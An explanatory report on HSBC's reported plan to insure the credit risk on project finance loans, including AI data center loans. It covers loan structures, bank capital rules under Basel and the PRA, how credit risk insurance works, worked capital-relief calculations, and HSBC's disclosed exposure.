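# HSBC's Plan to Insure the Credit Risk on Its Data Center Loans

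## Data center loans and why banks want to shed their risk

In late October 2026, Bloomberg reported that HSBC was in early talks with insurers about having them take on part of the credit risk in a series of project finance loans, some of them for AI data centers. The report, *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance* (Duarte and Baigorri, 2026), cited unnamed people. Credit risk is the risk that a borrower does not repay its debt. In project finance, lenders expect repayment mainly from the income of a single project and take the project's assets as security.

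A data center is a building that houses servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, puts the cost of an AI data center's shell at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt of capacity, and the total at $21 million to $31 million per megawatt including servers and GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. At those prices, a 100-megawatt site costs $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion.

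The biggest customers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. They build some data centers themselves and rent others. Renting can keep debt off their balance sheets, where it would hurt their credit ratings, because a separate company builds the site and borrows the money. Banks lend much of that money.

### One loan from construction to repayment

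A developer normally starts by setting up a project company, whose only business is the site. *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, by the law firm White & Case, describes joint ventures in which this company owns everything, including the land and the servers. The project company is also usually the borrower. If it fails, its lenders can seize what it owns but have little or no claim on the developer. This arrangement is known as limited-recourse or non-recourse debt.

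Lenders therefore examine the project's contracts closely before they commit. *Data Center Projects in Asia* (Mayer Brown, 2025) describes what they usually ask for. They want a creditworthy tenant to sign early, often well before construction starts, and preferably on take-or-pay terms, which require the tenant to pay for an agreed amount of capacity even if it goes unused. If the tenant's finances are weak, they may want a parent company's guarantee or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the tenant does not. They expect the builder to pay damages for finishing late. They also want step-in rights, which let them replace an operator that keeps failing.

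A Norwegian financing from August 2026 has the standard structure. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the borrower, Nscale, announced $790 million of senior secured project financing for a 108-megawatt AI data center in Narvik. "Senior secured" means that these lenders have first claim on the assets. ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and Norway's state export finance agency arranged the financing. Of the total, $725 million is a term loan, which the borrower repays over a fixed period, and $65 million is a revolving facility, which it can draw, repay and draw again. The total is about $7.3 million per megawatt, slightly below Cleary Gottlieb's range for a shell alone, so most of the funding for the chips presumably comes from elsewhere.

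Banks usually pay out this kind of loan in stages as the building goes up. Until the tenant moves in, the project has no income and interest accumulates. After that, the rent covers running costs first, then interest, then repayment of the loan. If part of the loan is still unpaid when it falls due, the project company has to refinance it by taking out a new loan to pay off the balance.

More is public about the contracts behind the debt in another Norwegian deal, which has no known link to HSBC. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* that JPMorgan began approaching lenders in August about $5 billion of debt for Volta, a data center company then seven months old. Volta's first major site is a campus at Tydal that belongs to the bitcoin miner Bitdeer. The loan terms are private, but Bitdeer (2026) published the lease terms. A Volta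 subsidiary will rent 121 megawatts of computing capacity for 16 years and pay about $4.7 billion, with annual increases of 3%. The subsidiary can end the lease without a fee at year ten. Bitdeer expects JPMorgan affiliates and another large financial institution to arrange about $1.3 billion of letters of credit to back Volta's obligations. Bitdeer aims to start the lease on half the capacity on December 31, 2026, and on the rest three months later.

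Volta's customer is the AI developer Anthropic, which signed a six-year, $10 billion contract for computing capacity. Volta uses Anthropic's payments to pay rent to Bitdeer and interest to whoever lends it the $5 billion. Bitdeer also intends to borrow against Tydal, and its lenders would rely on Volta's rent for repayment. Both groups of lenders would then depend on Anthropic's payments, Bitdeer's less directly than Volta's.

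Anthropic's contract runs for six years, but Volta owes rent for at least ten, and Stanciuc expects any lender to ask about that gap first. In The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026), Benchmark analyst Mark Palmer estimates the firmly committed rent at about $2.7 billion and the letters of credit at roughly four and a half years of average rent. A rough calculation from these figures puts the rent for years seven to ten at about $1.2 billion, assuming both contracts start together. If Anthropic left after year six and nobody replaced it, the letters of credit could therefore just about cover the rent owed to Bitdeer until Volta's exit date. They would not protect Volta's own lenders, because they pay the landlord, and the banks that issued them would then also seek repayment from Volta.

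Volta was marketing the debt by mid-October. In *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported high interest rates and a provision on credit ratings, which they took as signs that lenders were skittish.

### How a lender can lose money

The earliest risk is delay. Until the building is finished, the project company collects no rent while its interest bill grows, and a long enough delay can entitle the tenant to cancel the lease. Delays are often not the builder's fault. Cleary Gottlieb calls power the largest constraint on new data centers. Projects built in 2022 took five years to get from a request for a grid connection to commercial operation, compared with less than three years in 2008. Permits can also cause delays. New York State paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centers for up to a year, starting July 14, 2026. Lenders ask for contingency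 reserves to cover delays and for damages from the builder, though a builder is unlikely to pay willingly for a delay that the grid operator caused.

Once a data center is open, the loan's risk depends heavily on the tenant, and there is often only one. A hyperscaler with a long lease is about as safe as tenants get. Neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out computing power, are riskier, and lenders to the weaker ones look for a stronger company to back them. The chip company Broadcom provided such backing in a recent deal to finance Google's AI chips for Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt, according to the research group Epoch AI, and Broadcom supported $30 billion of it, which lowered the interest rate on that part. Some lenders declined the unsupported remainder because they had not seen Anthropic's finances in detail, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. Epoch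 AI sees the same unsupported debt as a sign that investors will now take Anthropic's risk directly. Probably both are right, and fewer investors will take the direct risk, with those who do wanting a higher interest rate.

A data center building lasts for decades, but Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of a GPU at around seven years and notes that some people think it could be as little as three. A lender whose collateral is mostly chips therefore needs to be repaid quickly. In August 2026 the neocloud CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan facility for computing equipment. The loan matures in about five years, but the customer contracts supporting it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). For the remaining two years or so, repayment depends on CoreWeave finding customers for chips that are no longer new. A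 landlord that supplies only the building and its power leaves this problem to the tenant, at least until new chips need more electricity or cooling than the building can deliver.

Outdated buildings are also the main worry in refinancing. White & Case warns that owners of older data centers may have to upgrade power and cooling, and that tenants may move to newer, cheaper sites when their leases end. Suppose a project company still owes $400 million when its loan matures, and its tenant's lease has two years left. Even if the tenant has always paid rent on time, the company could default, because few lenders would lend $400 million against two years of income and an aging building.

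None of this makes a default likely on the typical loan. In February, Insurance Journal (2026) quoted John Medina of the rating agency Moody's, who argued that the companies behind the vast majority of the investment have very profitable existing businesses that will not disappear. His argument is strong when the tenant is Microsoft or Google, but weaker when it is a very young company.

### The two limits on a bank

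A bank may want to hold fewer data center loans even if it considers them sound, because it faces limits on how much it can carry. These limits are based on its exposure, the amount it could lose on a borrower or sector, including money it has committed but not yet lent. Nscale's $65 million revolving facility counts toward its banks' exposure even while undrawn. A letter of credit also counts, although the bank that issues it may never have to pay.

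Capital requirements are one limit on how much a bank can lend. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The required amount depends on how risky the bank's assets are. Each asset has a risk weight under the regulations, and a bank's risk-weighted assets (RWAs) are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by its weight. The CET1 ratio is the bank's highest-quality capital, mainly shareholders' equity, as a percentage of its RWAs.

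A hypothetical bank with $70 billion of CET1 capital and $500 billion of RWAs has a CET1 ratio of 14%. If it lends $1 billion to a data center project at a risk weight of 100%, its RWAs rise to $501 billion and the ratio slips to 13.97%, a negligible change. Twenty loans of that size would lower the ratio to about 13.5%, which is a noticeable drop. To stay at 14% after those twenty loans, the bank would need another $2.8 billion of capital, on which shareholders expect a return. If it instead transfers part of the risk to someone else in a form its regulator accepts, it needs less capital for its existing loans and can use the difference to support new ones.

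The other limit is the bank's own cap on how much it will risk on any one borrower or sector. Regulators also restrict lending to single borrowers. A sector cap limits the losses if many similar loans go bad together, a danger that risk weights largely miss because they apply to each loan separately. Data center loans could go bad together because they depend on a fairly small group of tenants and on continued demand for AI computing. If the invented bank caps its data center exposure at $10 billion and already has $9.5 billion, it cannot add another $1 billion loan, however high its CET1 ratio.

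Banks in Asia seem to be getting close to that point. Andrew Ashman, who runs the Barclays team that arranges loans in the Asia-Pacific region, said in an interview that banks there report very high exposure to data centers. He expects them to favor borrowers they already know, or deals that pay more. Al-Eqtisadiah's *باركليز* (2026), a Bloomberg story that the Saudi newspaper ran in Arabic on September 1, includes his remarks and puts the region's data center loans at about $29 billion from the start of 2025. The 2026 portion, $15 billion, was a record and 27% more than in the same months of 2025. One borrower, DayOne Data Centers of Singapore, was in talks to double an existing loan to as much as $7 billion, nearly half the region's 2026 total at the time.

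Barclays has a commercial interest in arguing that the bank loan market cannot absorb the sums data centers are likely to need. Ashman's colleague Richard Satchwell, who made that claim, heads a business that raises money from bond investors instead. Still, other banks were acting as if the loan market's capacity was limited. Al-Eqtisadiah also cited Bloomberg reports from July, again based on unnamed people, that Crédit Agricole's investment bank had tried to get out of part of a Hong Kong data center loan and that Morgan Stanley had considered a risk transfer to hedge its exposure.

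### Demand for debt and the strain of October 2026

Borrowers will want far more than this. *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026), by Bloomberg's reporters in Claims Journal at the end of October 2026, cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that global spending on data centers will reach $6.7 trillion by 2030. The hyperscalers will pay for much of that total out of their own cash flow. Morgan Stanley, in a forecast cited by Cleary Gottlieb, expects spending of $2.9 trillion through 2028, of which about $1.5 trillion has to come from outside capital. Goldman Sachs analysts expect $5.3 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030, up from the $4.5 trillion they expected before companies reported their first-quarter results for 2026. These forecasts cover different periods and can't be combined into a single number, but Morgan Stanley's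 $1.5 trillion alone is about fifty times the Asian lending that had bankers talking about limits.

Earlier in 2026, investors had seemed eager to finance data centers. A subsidiary of the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds, which have low credit ratings, to pay for a data center building for CoreWeave. Investors ordered five times the amount on offer and accepted a yield, or annual return, of 7%, down from 10% in November for an earlier portion of the same project, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave’s borrowing costs just fell from 10% to 7%*.

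That mood did not last. In September, CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to give investors big concessions to get financing, The Information reported in *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. The concessions are notable because lenders say they want tenants like Meta. By the end of October, Duarte and Baigorri wrote, yields on bonds and loans tied to the AI buildout were "soaring". Rising yields make new borrowing more expensive and lower the price at which holders can sell existing debt.

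A measure of Meta's credit risk hit a record high in the second half of October, Claims Journal reported. The measure was most likely the price of a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. It rose because Meta's plan for more capital spending revived fears that the company would issue more debt. Investors seem to have worried more about the amount of debt they would have to absorb than about whether Meta could repay it. A bank nearing its sector cap has much the same problem. On October 26 Pablo Salame, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund firm Citadel, said the credit market was "getting jammed right now because it hasn't figured out a good way" to offload the risks of the surge in borrowing.

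### Ways to cut exposure

Banks have four common ways to reduce potential losses on existing loans. They can sell loans outright, giving up the interest along with the risk. They can buy derivatives such as credit default swaps, paying a regular fee to a counterparty that compensates them if a named borrower defaults. In a significant risk transfer (SRT), investors bear the first losses on a pool of loans in return for coupon payments, and usually deposit the money upfront. With credit risk insurance (CRI), the bank pays premiums and an insurer bears an agreed percentage of the losses on specific loans.

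Loan sales and swaps both rely on the market that Salame described as jammed. Swaps are also harder to use for project finance, because dealers readily quote them on a company like Meta but hardly ever on a project company in Narvik. SRTs and CRI look more practical for a bank with such loans, and HSBC was exploring both in October.

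## How credit risk insurance works and what it does for a bank's capital

A bank that buys credit risk insurance on a loan remains the lender. It collects the interest, deals with the borrower and bears any loss on the uninsured part of the loan. HSBC's terms are unknown, since Duarte and Baigorri named no insurer, premium or insured percentage. This section therefore describes the usual contract, with invented loans as examples.

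### From the first approach to a claim

A bank usually goes to a specialist broker, who shows the loan to several insurers. Their underwriters read much of what the bank's own credit staff read, including the lease, the construction contract and the cash flow forecast. Several insurers may share the risk on a large loan, each liable only for its own portion. Banks often arrange cover before they commit to a loan, because it affects how much they can offer. Ryan Murphy, a London underwriter at The Hartford, says in the insurer's *Data Center Financing and Credit Protection* that banks can use the cover to lend more to a data center project.

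The bank and the insurers then agree on the percentage to insure. Insurers want the bank to keep a substantial share so that it loses money alongside them if it has lent carelessly. The best available figures come from the *2025 Global Survey on Credit Risk Insurance* (2026) by IACPM, a trade association for bank staff who manage loan portfolios. The 46 firms that answered, 42 of them banks, had insurance on $191 billion out of $455 billion of loans and other credit at the end of 2024, or about 42%. Project finance was the largest category, with $28.2 billion insured.

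The premium is normally an annual percentage of the insured amount, so at 1.5%, cover on $50 million costs $750,000 a year. On a construction loan, the insured amount usually grows as the bank pays out the loan.

If the borrower misses a payment, the bank notifies the insurer and a waiting period begins, often lasting several months. In that time, the borrower may catch up or agree new terms with the lenders. If neither happens, the bank submits a proof of loss documenting what the borrower owed and failed to pay, and the insurer has a fixed time to settle the claim.

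Suppose a bank has lent $100 million, an insurer covers half, and the borrower defaults with the whole loan outstanding. The insurer pays the bank $50 million. If the bank later sells the site for $60 million, it gives half of that to the insurer, and each loses $20 million. However, many policies let the insurer pay its share of each installment on the date the borrower's payment was due, so the bank could take years to receive the full $50 million.

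### Exclusions and the lender's duties

The insurance covers non-payment for any reason, with a few exclusions. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Annual Trade Credit Survey* (2026) lists claims by regulated lenders that insurers in the London market had to accept in 2025. About three-quarters of them arose under policies that excluded losses from nuclear, biological, chemical or radioactive incidents and from the insolvency of the insured, which here means the bank. The insolvency exclusion makes sense for construction loans, because a project can fail when its lender collapses and stops paying out. Policies also commonly exclude war between the major powers. *What Basel 4 gets wrong about private credit insurance*, from the trade finance publication TXF, defends exclusions of this kind, arguing that the losses could be larger than private insurers can absorb.

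For a data center lender, the duties in the policy probably matter more than the exclusions. The bank has to pay premiums on time, keep its uninsured share and tell the insurer anything material about the risk. It usually also needs the insurer's consent before it agrees to major changes in the loan. If a bank applied for cover without disclosing that it knew the site's grid connection was running a year late, and the delay later caused a default, the insurer would have grounds to contest the claim. The insurer could also contest a claim if the bank had let the borrower release a tenant from part of its lease without the insurer's consent.

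Under English law, an insurer can refuse to pay at all if the bank deliberately or recklessly misdescribed the risk. If the misdescription was neither deliberate nor reckless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth, and the insurer may only be able to reduce the payment. Banks often negotiate further limits on these rights when they buy the policy.

TXF argues that none of this makes the insurance conditional in a way that should trouble regulators. It treats a bank's failure to keep its side of the contract as operational risk, which is the risk of loss from the bank's own errors and failed processes, and banks already hold capital against that. TXF is right that the bank would be at fault. But regulators calculate operational risk capital mainly from the size of a bank's business, so it does not rise with each policy the bank buys. A bank with two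 hundred insured loans has more chances to miss a notification deadline than a bank with ten, and its operational risk capital will barely reflect that.

### How it differs from insurance on the building

A data center also has property insurance, which covers different events from credit risk insurance. Property insurance pays for physical damage to the building and its equipment, such as from a fire, and owners can add cover for income lost during repairs. It pays nothing when the tenant leaves at the end of its lease, rents for older GPUs collapse, or the grid operator connects the site two years late, because these events do not involve physical damage.

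Credit risk insurance covers all three if they lead to a missed loan payment. It pays nothing after a fire if the borrower keeps paying. If a fire causes a default, the bank can claim on its credit policy. Any property insurance money the lenders later collect counts as a recovery, which the bank shares with the credit insurer.

### When supervisors let insurance reduce capital

Credit insurance lowers a bank's required capital only if the policy meets the regulator's conditions. These conditions come from the Basel framework, an international standard that national regulators write into their own rules. The framework has no separate category for credit insurance, so a policy has to qualify as a guarantee.

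The framework published by the Bank for International Settlements sets out what a guarantee must contain (BIS, 2020). The bank must have a direct claim on the insurer, and the contract must identify the loans it covers. The insurer cannot cancel the cover unless the bank stops paying for it, and cannot shorten the cover or raise its price because the borrower has weakened. The bank must be able to claim without first suing the borrower. No clause outside the bank's control may allow the insurer to avoid paying "in a timely manner" after a default.

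The waiting period made that last condition a problem in Britain. In 2018 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, proposed to define timely payment as payment within days. The law firm Clifford Chance warned in its briefing *PRA consults on interpretation of eligibility criteria for unfunded credit risk mitigation* (2018) that insurance policies typically take longer to pay out. The PRA dropped the definition in *Policy Statement PS8/19*. According to *PRA's new policy statement on credit risk*, in the magazine Global Trade Review, the lender must instead be certain when the insurer has to pay. On that reading, a fixed wait of several months can qualify, but a clause that let the insurer wait until the borrower's bankruptcy case ended would not, because nobody could know when that would be.

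The PRA's *Credit risk mitigation* (2024) confirms that banks may treat credit insurance as a guarantee if it functions like one. It also says the wording must leave "no practical scope" for the insurer to dispute or reduce its liability. In practice, the PRA accepts that policies contain duties the bank might breach, and it expects banks to have processes for meeting them. Every policy contains such duties, so hardly any would qualify if the test were applied literally. The PRA can also require extra capital for risks that remain after a policy has qualified.

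The insurer must also be eligible. Basel accepts any properly supervised insurer with a lower risk weight than the borrower. The UK rules are stricter. They have no separate class for insurers, so an insurer usually needs a financial strength rating from an agency before its cover counts, according to Clifford Chance's *Basel 3.1* (2024). The EU has created a class for the insurers it regulates.

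Basel 3.1, Britain's version of the latest Basel standards, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) confirmed that date after a one-year delay and left the substance of the 2024 credit risk rules unchanged. The PRA (2026) made a further rule amendment on July 21, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Some details of a policy can shrink the benefit even when it qualifies:

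- **A policy shorter than the loan.** The bank must scale down the cover. Under Basel's formula, a policy with three years left on a loan with five years left counts for about 58% of its face value.
- **A policy in another currency.** The standard reduction is 8%, so $50 million of cover in euros on a dollar loan counts as $46 million.
- **A deductible.** If the insurer pays nothing on small losses, the bank must apply a risk weight of 1,250% to the amount below the threshold. A $2 million deductible therefore creates $25 million of RWAs, which is why banks that want capital relief prefer to share every loss proportionally.

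### A worked example

Suppose a bank lends $100 million to a data center under construction and uses the standardized approach, which BIS describes as one of two broad methods for credit risk. Regulators set the risk weights under this approach. A project finance loan has a weight of 130% until the project is operational, and normally 100% afterward. "Operational" means that the project's cash flow covers its remaining obligations and its long-term debt is falling, so a data center can be open and still not count as operational. The UK rules from 2027 use the same weights.

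At 130%, the loan gives the bank $130 million of RWAs. Now an insurer rated AA- or better covers half. Insurers with that rating have a weight of 20%, and the bank may apply it to the insured half:

- Uninsured half: $50 million × 130% = $65 million
- Insured half: $50 million × 20% = $10 million

Risk-weighted assets (RWAs) fall from $130 million to $75 million. If the bank keeps capital equal to 14% of its RWAs, the $55 million reduction frees $7.7 million of capital.

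Freed capital is worth something only if the bank can use it. If its shareholders require a 17% return and it can earn that elsewhere, $7.7 million is worth about $1.3 million a year. (Both percentages are close to HSBC's own capital ratio and return target.) The bank therefore breaks even at a premium of about $1.3 million, or 2.6% of the insured $50 million. The size of the loan and the insured share cancel out, leaving a short formula:

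*Break-even premium = required return × capital ratio × (loan's weight − insurer's weight)*

Here that is 17% × 14% × 110%, or 2.6%.

This figure is before tax and doesn't count the losses the bank avoids. If the bank estimates a 1% chance of default each year and expects to lose 30% of the loan in a default, the insurance saves it another 0.3% of the insured amount a year, which raises the break-even premium to 2.9%.

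The calculation also leaves out a borrowing cost. Once the $7.7 million of capital has moved to other business, the bank has to borrow the same amount to keep funding this loan. At an interest rate of 5%, the benefit drops to about $0.9 million and the break-even premium to 1.8%. Tax raises the break-even premium, because a 17% return is normally an after-tax target and the bank can deduct the premium. With a 25% tax rate, the two adjustments roughly cancel, and the break-even premium is 2.7% before counting avoided losses. So 2.6% is a reasonable approximation.

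It is also the most the bank should pay for capital relief, and the market price may be much lower. If the loan earned 2.25% a year over the bank's funding costs, a 2.6% premium would exceed the income from the insured half. A bank might still accept that for the capital relief, but it would probably be better off making a different loan.

Supervisors have reason to scrutinize expensive cover because, as BIS's *High-cost credit protection* (2026) warns, it may allow capital arbitrage, meaning a fall in required capital without a matching fall in risk. If a policy's total premiums came close to the insured loss, the bank would in effect pay for the loss itself in installments, while its RWAs fell as if the insurer were bearing it.

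The capital saving also depends on how much of the loan the borrower has drawn. The example assumes the full $100 million, but the borrower may have drawn nothing on the day a construction loan closes. Banks count only part of an undrawn commitment as exposure. If that part were 40%, the proportion used in one of the PRA's own examples, the uninsured loan would start with $52 million of RWAs. Covering half of it would free only about $3.1 million of capital at first, rising toward $7.7 million as the borrower drew the rest during construction.

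Banks also buy insurance to lend more within their internal credit limits. In the IACPM survey, 91% of firms ranked this among their top three goals, compared with 74% for capital relief or a higher return on capital. The hypothetical bank in the previous section has $9.5 billion of data center exposure and a $10 billion cap. It could insure half of a new $1 billion loan and stay within the cap if its own rules counted only the uninsured half. Because the bank sets the cap itself, it could in principle recognize insurance that fails the Basel conditions.

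The amount of insurance banks buy depends heavily on the capital rules. IACPM found that banks had bought 74% of their cover, about $134 billion, at least partly for capital relief, and might not have bought it otherwise.

### Banks that use their own risk models

Most large banks have permission to use internal models for part of their lending. For project finance this can work in two ways, and both usually give a smaller benefit than the example above.

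Some banks sort each loan into a regulatory category, or "slot", according to features such as the strength of its contracts and its security. A project finance loan with several years to run has a risk weight of 70% if it is "strong" and 90% if it is "good". The PRA lets these banks apply the insurer's standardized risk weight to the insured part of a loan, as in the example, but only if the insurer has an external rating.

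The table applies the same formula to different cases. Each case assumes a $100 million loan with half insured, a 14% capital ratio and a 17% required return.

| Case | Loan's weight | Insurer's weight | Capital freed | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction, insurer rated AA- or better | 130% | 20% | $7.7 million | 2.6% |
| Under construction, insurer rated A- to A+ | 130% | 50% | $5.6 million | 1.9% |
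| Operational, insurer rated AA- or better | 100% | 20% | $5.6 million | 1.9% |
| Slotted as "good", insurer rated AA- or better | 90% | 20% | $4.9 million | 1.7% |
| Slotted as "strong", insurer rated AA- or better | 70% | 20% | $3.5 million | 1.2% |

A bank gains least from insuring its best loans, which are the ones insurers prefer to cover. Insuring a "strong" project saves less than half as much capital as insuring a construction loan under the standardized approach, so the bank can justify paying less than half the premium.

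Other banks estimate the risk of each loan directly, using models that start from the probability that the borrower will default and the share of the loan the bank would then lose, known as the loss given default. A regulatory formula turns these into a risk weight. For the insured part of a loan, the bank can substitute the insurer's probability of default for the borrower's. From 2027, however, it will have to use the PRA's figure of 45% for the loss if the insurer failed, instead of its own estimate.

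The modeled weight could be well below 130%. If a bank's model produced a weight of 60% for the construction loan and 20% for the insured half, the insurance would free $2.8 million of capital and the break-even premium would be about 1%.

A new minimum, the output floor, can raise that figure again. Once the floor is fully phased in, a bank's total RWAs cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the standardized approach would give for the whole bank. If the floor determines a bank's capital, the insurance helps by reducing the standardized total. The $55 million reduction in the example then lowers the bank's RWAs by about $40 million and frees $5.6 million, twice as much as under the bank's own model. Two banks could therefore value the same policy on the same loan quite differently, depending on whether the floor affects them.

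### Whether the insurer will pay

The main weakness of credit risk insurance is that it replaces some of the bank's dependence on the borrower with dependence on the insurer. Unlike most SRT investors, an insurer does not deposit the money upfront. If the data center's borrower defaults, the bank needs the insurer to be able to pay and to accept that the policy covers the loss.

An insurer can raise a bank's capital requirement well before it fails. If a rating agency cut the insurer in the example from AA- to A, its risk weight would rise from 20% to 50%. The bank's RWAs would increase by $15 million and it would need $2.1 million more capital, even though nothing had changed at the data center. If the insurer collapsed, the bank's RWAs would return to the full $130 million.

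GTR's *Credit insurance market braces for Basel 3.1* cites a finding by the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, that no credit insurer in the EU had yet defaulted. Banks and insurers have used that record to argue for easier capital rules. They also told the PRA that policyholders rank ahead of an insolvent insurer's other creditors, so a bank with a claim should lose less than 45% of it.

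The PRA rejected this because most of an insurer's debts are claims by policyholders, which leaves few other creditors for a bank to rank ahead of. It also considered that some of the industry's arguments showed only that insurers seldom default, which banks can already reflect in the probability of default, and not that creditors lose little when an insurer does default. The PRA's logic seems right, because a record with no defaults contains no information about how much a bank would recover after one.

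There is better evidence on whether solvent insurers pay. Banks in the IACPM survey reported that insurers paid 100% of their claims in 2023 and 2024, but the published results do not include the number of claims or how long payment took.

A2Z Risk Services compiled more detailed figures for the Lloyd's Market Association and two other London trade bodies, using data from brokers and insurers. In 2025 insurers had to accept 136 claims from regulated lenders, worth $438.5 million. They paid three claims, worth $14.3 million, late because of problems in processing the payments. Four more, worth $88.9 million, or a fifth of the total value, went unpaid that year while insurers asked the authorities how sanctions applied. That delay had nothing to do with whether the claims were valid. From 2021 through 2025, insurers had to accept 878 claims worth about $2.9 billion.

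These numbers are good evidence that London insurers generally honor claims they accept. They are much weaker evidence about disputes, because the survey counts only claims that the insurer was contractually required to accept. It leaves out claims that an insurer successfully rejected because the bank had hidden a problem or missed a deadline, so it can't be used to calculate a rejection rate.

The claims also differ greatly from a default on a large data center loan. In 2025, 126 of the 136 claims were trade-related, and the average claim was about $3.2 million. Only ten, worth $58 million in total, were for other kinds of lending. A claim for the insured half of a $100 million data center loan would have been $50 million, about 15 times the average and more than a tenth of the year's total. An insurer has far more reason to hire lawyers over a claim that large than over one for $3 million,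 so a bank relying on such a policy would be wise to assume that the insurer will check every clause.

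## HSBC's talks with insurers and the size of its data center lending

HSBC approached insurers in two steps, according to a Bloomberg report by Duarte and Baigorri that Insurance Journal carried on October 30, 2026. The bank first gauged their interest in covering a portfolio made up only of data center loans. It then began talks about a series of project finance deals, only some of them tied to AI infrastructure. Bloomberg's sources, who asked not to be named because the matter is private, said the talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal.

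### What is known about the talks

These people are the only source for the details, but HSBC did not deny them. A representative said that the plans were part of the bank's normal portfolio management and that its exposure to data centers was small. By describing the plans, the representative more or less confirmed that HSBC was considering insurance, but did not confirm the order of events or how insurers responded.

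An HSBC spokesperson declined to comment in September, when Bloomberg reported that the bank was discussing an SRT on data center loans, according to *AI融資丨滙控傳通過SRT交易對沖數據中心貸款風險*, the Hong Kong Economic Journal's summary of the Bloomberg story.

Duarte and Baigorri did not name an insurer or give a price or amount. Beinsure's October 29 trade summary, *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (2026), notes that these details are missing, and no later report appears to provide them. Both summaries relied on Bloomberg, so neither is independent evidence about the talks.

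Duarte and Baigorri did not explain the switch from a pure data center portfolio to a mixed group of loans. Insurers may have balked at a portfolio of loans that could all default together. A mix that also included, say, wind farms and toll roads would spread the risk. Or HSBC may have wanted to insure its project finance lending more generally. That would be unremarkable, since banks in the IACPM survey had insured more project finance than any other kind of lending. HSBC may also still want separate cover for the data center portfolio.

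It is also unclear whether HSBC has already made the loans, since "project finance deals" could include loans still under negotiation. Insuring existing loans would reduce the risk HSBC carries now, while insuring new ones would only limit how much risk it adds, and its total lending to data centers could still grow.

### What HSBC has disclosed about its data center loans

Pam Kaur, HSBC's chief financial officer, made the most direct public statement about the size of this lending on the bank's third-quarter results call on October 27 (HSBC, 2026). According to Duarte and Baigorri, she said that HSBC was "not a big player at all" in US data center lending and that the same was true in Asia. She added that such lending was "not a significant part of our growth story".

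Kaur discussed market position and strategy but gave no dollar amount. She also left out Europe and the Middle East, where HSBC has large businesses, although the representative who described the exposure as small set no geographic limit. Kaur had some reason to play the subject down, because investors were already nervous about AI debt, but a finance chief who misleads investors on a results call risks serious legal trouble. Her description is probably accurate, but it could fit a wide range of amounts.

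That range is wide mainly because HSBC is so big. It had total assets of $3,445 billion at the end of September. According to HSBC's *Interim Report* (2026), its loans to customers were $1,033.8 billion at the end of June, before allowances for losses. Data center loans of $10 billion would be about 1% of that. HSBC could fairly call that share small, yet $10 billion is also roughly the amount of AI infrastructure credit that Barclays was seeking to insure.

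HSBC's accounts do not settle the question, because the table of corporate loans by industry has no line for data centers. A data center loan might be in any of several categories, depending on how HSBC classifies the borrower:

- **Real estate and construction**, with $86.0 billion of loans, if the borrower mainly owns and leases a building.
- **Publishing, audiovisual and broadcasting**, with $29.0 billion, if HSBC uses this line for information businesses generally.
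- **Non-bank financial institutions**, with $105.0 billion, if HSBC lent to a fund or finance company that in turn lent to the data center.

HSBC's loans to companies and financial institutions grew by $18.4 billion in Asia and $3.3 billion in the US during the first half of 2026, excluding currency effects. HSBC attributed the growth to multiple industries. Some of the new lending may have gone to data centers, but it is hard to tell from these figures.

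The loan figures also leave out money HSBC has promised but not yet lent. At the end of June, it had $265.5 billion of loan and other credit commitments to companies, compared with $446.9 billion of loans to them. Undrawn commitments are probably unusually large for data centers under construction.

### What the $1 billion portfolio shows

The best dollar evidence of the size of HSBC's data center lending is the portfolio for the possible SRT, which Duarte and Baigorri put at more than $1 billion of data center-linked loans. HSBC has not confirmed the figure, and the September report said the deal's size could still change. If the figure is roughly right, HSBC has at least about $1 billion in data center loans, or about 0.1% of its customer loans and 0.2% of its loans to companies.

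The total is probably higher, because a bank chooses which loans to put into an SRT. It may leave out a loan because the contract restricts sharing information with investors, because the borrower is in a country that investors dislike, or because the loan is about to be repaid. It may also include only part of each loan. A bank that had lent $150 million to a project could put $100 million into the portfolio and leave out the rest.

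It is hard to tell how much HSBC's total data center lending exceeds $1 billion. The $1 billion portfolio could be most of that lending or a modest share of it. The total also depends on what counts as "data center-linked", which could include a loan to a power company that supplies a data center as well as a loan to the data center itself. If the portfolio includes undrawn commitments, HSBC may so far have lent well under $1 billion of it.

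The insurance talks do not provide a second figure that could be added to this one, because the portfolio HSBC first showed insurers may have been the same as the SRT portfolio, overlapped with it or been separate. A bank considering two ways to hedge the same loans would naturally ask about both before choosing.

### Why the amount arranged differs from the amount kept

Announcements of new loans usually give the size of the whole loan, so they can overstate a single bank's exposure. HSBC helped to raise $856 million for Princeton Digital Group, an Asian data center company, through green loans, which fund projects that meet agreed environmental criteria. That total came from all the lenders, and HSBC's own share could be much smaller.

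When a bank arranges a large loan, it earns a fee for negotiating the terms with the borrower and finding other lenders to join. Sometimes it also underwrites the loan, which means promising to lend the money itself if too few others want to. It then sells pieces to other banks and keeps a share that fits its own limits.

Suppose four banks arranged the $856 million together and each underwrote a quarter, or $214 million. If each then sold half of its share, it would keep $107 million. Each could still announce an $856 million deal, and anyone who added up the announcements would count $3.4 billion of lending, although the four banks would hold only $428 million between them.

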